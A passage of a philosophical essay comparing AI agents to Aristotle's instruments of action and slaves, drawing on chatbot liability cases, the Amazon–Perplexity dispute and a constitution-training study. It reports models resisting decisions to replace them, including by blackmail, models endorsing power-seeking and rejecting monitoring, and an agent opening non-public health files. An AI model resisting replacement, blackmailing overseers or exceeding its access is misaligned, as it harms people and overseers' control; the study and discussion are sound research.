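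Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

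The result resembles the Roman rule that an owner was liable for the debts of a slave he had put in charge of a shop, although the tribunal did not rely on the idea of an appointment. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information but sold nothing. The tribunal did not have to decide how a business and a developer should share the loss, because the claim was only against the airline.

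In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle worry about arguments like Air Canada's. They argue that agency is a status people grant to others, along with holding them accountable, rather than a property that a system can have more or less of. Companies that describe their products as increasingly agentic may therefore shift blame from themselves to the software. This is persuasive about blame, since a chatbot cannot pay C$812, but less persuasive as a case that talk of more and less autonomy is incoherent. Anthropic can measure how long Claude Code runs before it stops, which is useful to know whether or not anyone calls the program an agent.

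### Who visits the shop

In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, as in Ana's case, the software acts for the buyer. Perplexity's Comet agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed to pause such shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a computer-fraud law, and temporarily barred its agent from Amazon.

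The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August 2026. A defendant violates the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Comet's agent shops on Amazon only when a user directs it to, so the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, this was the first decision by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents may lawfully enter online platforms for their users. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

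The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal Act and a similar Californian one, and the lawsuit continues in the lower court. They did not hold that a shop must serve customers who send software to shop for them, and Amazon might still argue that such customers break its terms of use. Some accounts make the ruling sound broader. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) says that retailers and publishers now face agents that "no statute lets them bar".

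By this reasoning, Ana is the one who visits the railway's website. This fits the Restatement's view of software as an instrument, but not the way Perplexity describes its own product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records that Perplexity says AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages, and uses this to justify ignoring the file in which websites tell automated programs what to leave alone. But if Ben logged in to the railway's website for Ana, he would be the one accessing it. Perplexity's success in court depended on its agent being more like a browser than like Ben.

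### Supervising an agent that cannot be sued

Legal scholar Noam Kolt thinks agency law is still useful for software that is not legally an agent. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he draws on it and on economists' work on the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests and not their own. He finds three features of this problem in AI agents: they have information their users lack, they exercise discretion, and their loyalty is uncertain. Ana's agent has processed every Friday train while she sees only one, it selects the fare, and it follows instructions from a travel company that may earn more from some tickets than others.

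People usually deal with these problems by offering incentives, watching the agent and enforcing the contract. Kolt argues that these methods may work badly when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it acts very fast and on a large scale. Ana can promise Ben a share of any money he saves, or stop asking him for favours, but the software doesn't want money or worry that she will stop using it. Kolt concludes that society needs new technical and legal arrangements based on three principles: inclusivity, so that agents serve people besides their users; visibility, so that others can see what agents are doing; and liability for the harm they cause.

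Yang and colleagues report a more optimistic view from Perplexity, that an AI assistant can serve a single user, whereas a human agent often has several clients and conflicting incentives. The software has no other clients of its own, but the company that deploys it has other interests and writes its standing instructions. Anthropic's data also gives some support to Kolt's concern about supervision. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks. People seem to supervise complex tasks less, even though mistakes in them are harder to spot.

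An agent can also affect people who never dealt with its user or its developer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent could not answer for this, because it cannot pay compensation, appear before an inquiry or promise not to do it again. OpenAI is the obvious party to answer because it made the agent. If a customer had told the agent to open the files, responsibility might be shared. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the customer would be the one who accessed the portal, though that ruling has no force in Australia. If OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes, no customer shares the blame. In either case, Medicare's patients had given the agent no instructions and, unlike Ana, had no way to interrupt it.

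## Whether an AI agent is an instrument of action

The software that buys Ana's ticket to Boston does an errand that a household slave might have done for an Athenian. By Aristotle's definition, it would be a slave only if it were an instrument of action, an assistant, alive, human, separate from its owner and wholly its owner's. A coat is an instrument of action but meets only three of these six conditions, since people use it in living, it is separate from its owner, and it belongs to him. So software could be an instrument of action without being a slave.

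### Aristotle's six conditions

Ana's agent makes nothing, because the railway runs the train and issues the ticket, and the agent only gets the ticket for her. The ticket is something besides the use of the agent, as cloth is something besides the use of a shuttle, but this doesn't make it the agent's product. Laying out a cloak also has a result, a cloak ready to put on, and if every result counted as a product, no household slave would assist with action. Aristotle's test must therefore be whether the instrument makes a new thing, and an agent that books a seat doesn't make one.

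The case for production is that a language model only generates output. *Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems* calls generative AI a "poietic agent", from *poiesis*, because it can create new things that carry meaning. That description fits a model writing an essay. But in Ana's errand the output is mostly button identifiers, which the surrounding code uses up as it clicks the buttons, so it resembles a spoken order more than a book. Reijers, in *Robots*, argues that we should understand robots by what they do and not merely by what they are, and he links basic actions into chains and practices. On this approach, a click is part of a purchase and the purchase is part of a journey, so whether an agent serves action depends on the errand, not on the model inside the agent.

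An assistant carries out somebody else's orders, and in *Politics* I.2 the master foresees what the slave then does. Ana foresaw that she had to be in Boston by noon on Friday, but the agent planned the journey. Mitchell and colleagues define AI agents by their ability to create plans that suit the context, and planning looks like the deliberation that Aristotle denies to natural slaves. In *Ethics* III he says that we deliberate about how to reach our ends, which the agent seems to do when it compares trains.

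In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12, Aristotle calls the ability to do whatever leads to a given target, good or bad, cleverness (*deinotes*). Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires good ends. An agent that finds the 6:10 is at most clever, since Ana supplied the target. Ober and Tasioulas (2024) similarly observe in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* that even people who expect machines to match human intelligence usually mean by intelligence achieving a given goal, without the capacity to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. A cook who decides when to light the fire is also clever, but he is still an assistant. Ana's agent therefore meets this condition as long as its goal and its limits come from her.

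Philosophers disagree about whether software acts at all. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, divides them into sceptics and believers. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, is a sceptic because she thinks an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say that AI systems have some degree of agency, which they define as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. The two definitions are compatible, since Ana's agent can change the railway's records without reflecting on anything. The dispute does not affect whether an AI agent meets the condition of being an assistant, because carrying out orders is enough for that. Striano, in *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, questions the usual contrast between human agency and non-human instruments. Aristotle never accepted that contrast, since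 he counts the ship's lookout, who is human, as an instrument.

Ana's agent is not alive in Aristotle's sense, because it is not a natural body with organs. In *On the Soul* II.1, he says that if an axe were a natural body, being an axe would be its soul, but an axe has no internal source of movement and rest. An AI agent might seem to have such a source, because it keeps working through many steps after Ana starts it. Galluzzo (2024), in *Automatic Puppets, Toy Carts, and Robots*, asks whether automata threaten Aristotle's sharp line between artificial and living things. Cooper (2025), in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, argues that the growing autonomy of AI could justify redrawing the line between artefacts and natural substances.

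Aristotle knew of artefacts that kept moving after a small push. In *Movement of Animals* he compares the way animals move to the way automatic puppets do, but notes that an animal's parts expand and contract with heat and cold, whereas a puppet's parts do not change. He evidently did not think that a thing was alive just because it moved by itself. Cooper may be right that "artefact" is too crude a word for software that plans, but the software has no life to maintain, whatever we call it. Ana's agent is therefore a lifeless instrument, even though it does an assistant's job.

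Aristotle's definition of the natural slave covers only human beings, so an AI agent cannot be a natural slave, however obedient it is.

The agent easily meets the condition of being separate. It runs on a company's computers and can go on working after Ana closes her laptop. *Artificial intelligence in ancient Rome* describes ancient slaves as "prosthetic extensions of others" who were both persons and things, and finds the same dilemma in digital technology today. A prosthesis is also separable, so this description does not count against the agent being separate. It is more relevant to the comparison with a hand.

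The hardest condition for Ana's agent to meet is belonging wholly to one owner, because she owns neither the model nor the app. She resembles someone who hires a slave for the day. A hired slave was a living possession, but he belonged to his owner, not the hirer. If the agent belongs to anyone, it belongs to the companies behind it, and to them it is a source of income, as the miners were to Nicias. Someone who downloads a published model such as Mistral-7B and runs it at home is in a different position, because no one else can give that copy orders. Other people have identical copies, but the downloader still owns this one. Ownership therefore depends on the arrangement between the people concerned, not on anything in the software. A hired agent can still serve Ana's action without being her possession, just as a borrowed coat keeps its wearer warm.

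### Whether the shuttle now weaves by itself

Aristotle described self-working instruments only to explain why masters needed slaves. Mitchell and colleagues list these instruments among the forerunners of AI agents, but take him to be speculating that automata could replace slavery. Still, Ana's agent seems to fit his description, since it works on command, and other agents start by themselves when a bill falls due.

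Ana's agent, however, is more like the weaver's assistant who works the shuttle than like a shuttle that weaves by itself, because it handles other instruments: the browser, the buttons on the railway's website and her stored card. The self-weaving shuttle, which needs nobody to handle it, would correspond to a railway website that sold Ana a ticket whenever her diary showed a meeting in Boston, with no agent involved. Aristotle calls the assistant and the hand instruments before other instruments, and the phrase fits the agent too. But the assistant and the hand are both alive, and his classification has no place for a lifeless assistant.

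Other Greeks may have found automata easy to imagine. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* argues that automata seemed plausible to Athenians before the engineers of the third century BCE built any, because the slave gave them a model of what a robot might do. The web version, Stanford Humanities Center's *Did Greeks Believe Their Robots*, concludes that a slave economy, like every economy, never invents a technology that overthrows it. This claim is too sweeping to prove from the Greek evidence alone, but it is a useful caution against assuming that AI agents will end the need for human assistants. Ana no longer has to ask her friend Ben to buy the ticket, but Margaryan points out that people still train, explain and maintain AI systems. Margaryan also cites the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who conceded in 1960 that some people might stay "in the loop" mainly to serve the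 machines.

### Four errands

After a slave lays out a cloak, his master still has to wear it. An errand assists with action in this sense if the principal still has to perform the action once the errand is done, whether or not anyone owns the agent.

Suppose Marek has an agent write an app for tuning guitars, and sells the app. The agent is an instrument of production because it makes a separate product, which strangers use as they wore the cloaks a slave wove for the market. Marek may live on the income, but if that made the agent an instrument of action, the shuttle would be one too. The agent is still an instrument of production if he keeps the app for himself. Tuning his guitar with the app is like wearing a coat, but the agent that wrote it is like the shuttle. *Robot action*, a post on the blog This Public Address, takes I.4 to mean that more production does not amount to a better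 life, but Marek might agree and still need an agent that produces things.

When the agent books Ana's journey, it serves action, because she still has to catch the train and do whatever she is going to Boston to do. Going to Boston is as good a case as going to the Assembly, since I.4 concerns daily living and its examples are a coat and a bed. The strict sense of action in the *Metaphysics* might exclude a journey, which is incomplete until the traveller arrives, but I.4 does not seem to require that sense. If a ticket tout used the same agent to buy two hundred seats and resell them, the agent would still make nothing, but it would serve trade for profit, which Aristotle separates from a household's use of its goods. That case does not fit neatly into either of his two classes of instrument.

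An agent that manages a household's bills and diary is the nearest equivalent of the slave in I.4. Suppose that Lena and Omar have one. It is an instrument of action when it pays their electricity bill on the due date. The payment is their action because they decided to pay what they owe, just as a master who sends his slave to return a deposit is the one who returns it. The agent is also an instrument of action when it reminds Omar of his mother's birthday and he rings her.

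But managing a diary also involves choices. Suppose that Omar's manager and his sister invite him to dinner on the same evening, and the agent accepts the manager's invitation and declines the sister's because it has ranked work first. Nobody in the household made that decision, so the agent has taken over the steward's job. For Aristotle, the person who directs an act by thought acts most fully, so if software with no share in action does the directing, nobody acts fully in deciding how Omar spends the evening. The agent stops assisting Lena and Omar when, instead of carrying out their decisions, it settles questions they would want to decide for themselves.

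Two writers see a larger danger in this. *Aristotle on AI*, a working paper on a Duke University website, argues that Aristotle would accept AI as an instrument that gives people time for friendship and thought, but would object if it began to judge for them. Bhorat (2023), in *Digital Despotism and Aristotle on the Despotic Master–Slave Relation*, reverses the usual comparison by likening people, rather than AI, to Aristotle's slave, because automated data processing can make them lose part of what they are and how they think. One misjudged dinner is far from despotism, but a family that stopped making such choices would resemble Aristotle's natural slave in one respect, since it would follow someone else's reasoning instead of its own.

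### The letter of condolence

Suppose the husband of Ana's friend Ruth dies, and Ana tells an agent to write to Ruth in her name. By the test of the shuttle this is production, because a letter exists afterwards, and like a shoe, the letter may be good whoever made it. But Ana wanted the letter in order to console her friend, and consoling a friend is an action, whose end lies in the doing. In *Nicomachean Ethics* II.4 Aristotle adds that to act as a virtuous person does, someone must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character.

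Another person can carry out some actions of this kind. When a man returns a deposit, his choice makes the act just, and anybody can deliver the money because that is what his friend is owed. Condolence differs because of what the bereaved person needs. In *Nicomachean Ethics* IX.11, Aristotle suggests that friends may lighten grief by their presence and by the thought that they share the pain. If Ana spent ten seconds on her request, a page of tender sentences will lead Ruth to believe something false about Ana.

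Ana could reply that she really is grieving and is simply bad with words, so Ruth's belief will be true. She could add that people who could not write have long dictated to scribes, and that many others send printed cards. This is a good reply, but it works better for some uses of the agent than for others. Someone dictating to a scribe chooses what to say, and someone sending a printed card does not pretend to have written the verse. If Ana asks for a draft, strikes out whatever is not true of her, and adds the story of the afternoon when Ruth's husband mended her bicycle, then the agent has helped her as a dictionary might, and the condolence is hers. If the agent writes and sends a letter that she never reads, it leaves her nothing to do beyond arranging for the letter, which is kind but less than Ruth will suppose she did.

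Ana can therefore delegate writing the letter, but not condoling with Ruth. Ober and Tasioulas say that AI systems might do what a virtuous person would do, but without a settled disposition to act for the reasons that make it right. They quote Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson's point that a soldier who defuses a bomb has courage and a robot that defuses one does not. The robot is still an adequate substitute, because what matters most is that the bomb does not explode. Their principle gives a worse result for Ana's letter, because the agent does the writing but nobody condoles with Ruth, which is what Ana set out to do.

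### Whether an agent is like its user's hand

Bryson (2010), a computer scientist, says that we should understand robotics as a way to extend our own abilities and pursue our own goals. If AI agents are literally extensions of their users, Aristotle's comparison of the slave to a part of his master's body might suit software better than it suited slaves, since no one has shown that software has wishes that conflict with its user's.

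But a company trains the model, whereas only Ana trained her hand. This doesn't weaken the comparison with slaves, because the man in Syracuse taught other people's slaves their duties. It does weaken the comparison with a hand, because the company's training and standing instructions still shape what the agent does when Ana gives it an order. A man and his hand have one interest, but Ana and the travel company may want different things from the same purchase, so the agent would be a hand working for both at once.

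Many people also use the same model at the same time. Aristotle says each soul must use its own body, but a model carries out orders from anyone who opens the app. In this respect it is more like a flute, which any player can pick up, than like a hand.

Unlike a hand, an AI model can argue against a decision about its own work. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) gave models an inbox of staff emails reporting such a decision, for example a plan to replace the model or to require approval for its actions. They then recorded how often the model worked against the decision by asking for reconsideration, bargaining for an exemption or resorting to blackmail. Models trained on one set of written principles did this significantly more often than models trained on another. Developers can therefore partly choose how closely an agent resembles a hand.

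W. W. Fortenbaugh's rival model, in which the master is like reason and the slave like desire, fits an agent somewhat better, because people direct agents in words and an agent can refuse. But an agent does not share in Ana's life as her desires do. The craftsman and his instrument are the closest of Aristotle's pairs to Ana and her agent. A craftsman can put down a chisel and somebody else can use it, and nobody thinks the chisel has a part in the craftsman's good.

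### Whether an agent must intend to serve

Aquinas held that a living instrument must intend to serve its principal and that a lifeless one need not. Ana's agent fits neither description well. She gives it an order and does not guide each step as a carpenter guides an axe. But for Aquinas an order moves a servant through his will, and nobody has shown that the software has a will. Mitchell and colleagues note that philosophers usually explain intentional action by an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and that AI agents are not known to have such mental states.

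A developer could train an agent to state that it acts only on Ana's behalf, but the statement would be weak evidence of intention. Because a model's statements need not match its conduct, Del Pinal and colleagues asked models which statements they would endorse and then tested their behavior separately. The answers and the behavior broadly agreed. This is evidence of a stable disposition, but it does not establish intention, since a thermostat also has a stable disposition.

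For the ticket, the agent's lack of intention hardly matters. Pressing the button on a railway's payment page has a clear meaning, unlike pouring water over a child, and Ana's request supplies whatever intention the purchase needs. The difficulty comes when the agent departs from the request. If it pays $310 when her limit was $150, Ana did not intend the purchase, and neither did the agent if it has no intentions, but Ana may still have to pay.

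*An Agent or a Tool?* (2025) argues that we can describe an AI system as an agent only if this explains events better than saying that people used a tool, especially where human agents are involved. "Ana bought a ticket with some software" is the better explanation of the $128 purchase. Under the tool description, we would look for the cause of the $310 purchase in the model, the company's instructions or the web page. Calling the software an agent adds little unless it has reasons of its own.

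Of these errands, Aquinas's condition matters most for the letter of condolence. The outward act of sending it can be a consolation, a formality or a sales technique, depending on the intention behind it. If the agent cannot intend to console anyone, the intention must be Ana's, and it must affect the words, as it does when she reads and corrects them.

### A natural slave in ten articles

Del Pinal and colleagues have come closer than anyone else to building the slave Aristotle described. They used Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites draft answers according to a written list of principles, or "constitution". The rewritten answers then become training data. They based a "Subordinate agent" constitution on *Politics* I and a "Virtuous agent" constitution on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and compared both with a general "helpful and harmless" one. They then removed the labels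 and asked the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to rate how well each constitution reflected Aristotle's natural slave. Both gave the Subordinate constitution 9 out of 10 and the Virtuous one 1 or 0.

The high score is puzzling when one compares the articles with Aristotle's text.

| The Subordinate constitution | *Politics* I | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The user has full deliberative reason, and the assistant accepts guidance from the user | The master can deliberate and the natural slave cannot | Close |
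| The assistant does not determine the final ends of action | The natural slave cannot deliberate for himself | Narrower, since the assistant may still choose means |
| It obeys "lawful and reasoned commands" | Abuse of authority harms both master and slave | The constitution adds a legal limit |
| It serves humanity and is loyal to human society | The slave belongs to one master and serves him | Different |
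| It regards dependence on human beings as good for it | A natural slave is better off with a master | Close |
| No article on ownership, or on action and production | The slave is a possession and an instrument for action | Missing |

The constitution reproduces Aristotle's account of obedience but leaves out his definition of the slave in I.4. The two language models apparently rated the theme of subordination, so their scores do not show that the trained models are instruments of action.

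The experiment is more informative about what happens when an instrument can follow orders from anyone. In one test, the models responded to 779 statements in 13 categories, such as wanting power or rejecting human monitoring. At every level of training, the Virtuous models accepted more of the attitudes that the researchers counted as dangerous in a very capable AI, and the Subordinate models accepted the fewest. But on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the Subordinate models complied with more requests than the Virtuous models did. All the training still made the models safer than before. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with larger models and found the same pattern.

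The first result is partly built into the design. The Virtuous constitution instructs the assistant to treat every instruction "as an object of judgment" and to refuse degradation, so a model trained on it could be expected to resist orders. The second result is more interesting, because the Subordinate constitution limits obedience to lawful commands and its training examples included refusals to help a thief. Del Pinal and colleagues explain the result by saying that a system designed to comply with people in authority will also comply when their purposes are bad. This agrees with Garver's reading, which implies that the worth of a slave's errand depends on what his master wants.

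### What the label implies about moral status

Aristotle called both coats and slaves instruments of action. A coat cannot be wronged, while the slaves of Athens suffered terrible wrongs, so calling an AI agent an instrument of action does not show whether it can be wronged. Aristotle's definition of a slave also requires being human, which excludes software but does not settle the question. If some future system could suffer, its suffering would matter whether or not the definition covered it.

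Some writers deliberately call machines slaves. Bryson argues that robots "should be built, marketed and considered legally as slaves", and she counts digital assistants as robots. Her purpose is to protect people. She grants that slavery meant dehumanisation, but asks whether dehumanisation is wrong when its object is not human. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, also put human welfare first, but they reject the word because a robot has no humanity to take away and so cannot be dehumanised. By Aristotle's definition too, a machine that cannot be dehumanised is not a slave, and calling it one adds nothing to calling it an instrument.

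The word may still harm people. *Beyond the Command* (2021), a feminist study of machines designed for social interaction, argues that machines wholly subservient to human demands revive the relation of master and slave and present it as legitimate. This objection doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings. It is weaker against software that submits a form than against a talking assistant that apologises and obeys. Wales (2020), in *Empathy and Instrumentalization*, finds the second kind troubling because social AIs will give people the experience of communion with another person, but will have no subjectivity of their own and will be sold as subservient instruments. A user could practise giving orders to something that feels like a person.

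Ober and Tasioulas instead want AI systems to be "intelligent tools" that people use only after settling the moral ends and means, and they treat Aristotle's theory of natural slavery as a warning against building anything more. They say that if we did create machines with human or superhuman reason, we could not morally use them as tools, because that would repeat Aristotle's mistake. In a lecture abstract on the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Josiah Ober* page, Ober calls ancient slavery "a premodern prototype of one version of AI" and lists the questions it raised, including whether an instrument can be a friend.

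Ober and Tasioulas's warning needs a premise that they do not fully defend. They base morality on human nature, and say that a being with a different nature might have a different morality and a good that we cannot understand. Yet they also say that using such a being as a tool would repeat Aristotle's error of denying that some people had reason when they did. This second claim assumes that having reason is enough to make it wrong to use any being, human or not, merely as an instrument. That premise is plausible and may be right, but their Aristotelian account of human nature does not establish it. Their argument also does not apply to the software that books Ana's train. They wrote in 2024 about systems that, in their view, lacked human understanding and could not question their goals, and they expected that to remain true for some time.

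*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) raises the possibility that too much focus on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, could turn AIs into slaves. It would prefer agents that understand what matters to others and behave as responsible members of society. This Public Address' *Productive Slaves* starts from Aristotle's question in I.13 about whether a slave has any excellence beyond usefulness, and asks at what point excellent machines would deserve their masters' privileges. Aristotle thought that a slave could have some virtue and remain a slave, so on his view excellence at a task does not entitle anyone to privileges. It is better to ask whether a system has interests than how good it is at its work.

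Del Pinal and colleagues argue that if an AI system could fare well or badly, training it to be subordinate would damage its chances of flourishing, because a rational agent flourishes by having its own projects, self-respect and freedom from arbitrary control. They acknowledge that the argument depends on this view of welfare. If welfare is instead getting what one wants, a system trained to want only to serve might be doing very well. Their experiment measures what models endorse and do, so it cannot show whether any of them can fare well or badly.

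The idea of an AI that is happy to serve repeats Aristotle's defence of slavery. No human being fitted his description of the natural slave, but a developer might be able to make software that fits much of it, because it is clever but has no ends of its own. If the software has no welfare, its owner neither wrongs nor benefits it. If it does have welfare, Charles Kahn's objection to Aristotle's theory applies here too, since needing care does not justify being owned.

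*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that treating future AI systems as legal objects may affect the absolute prohibition of slavery, and notes that slavery arguably caused conceptual confusion in Roman and early American law. A Roman slave was both a thing his owner could sell and a person who could commit theft. Software that buys a train ticket does not create this confusion at present, because nobody has shown that it is more than a thing.
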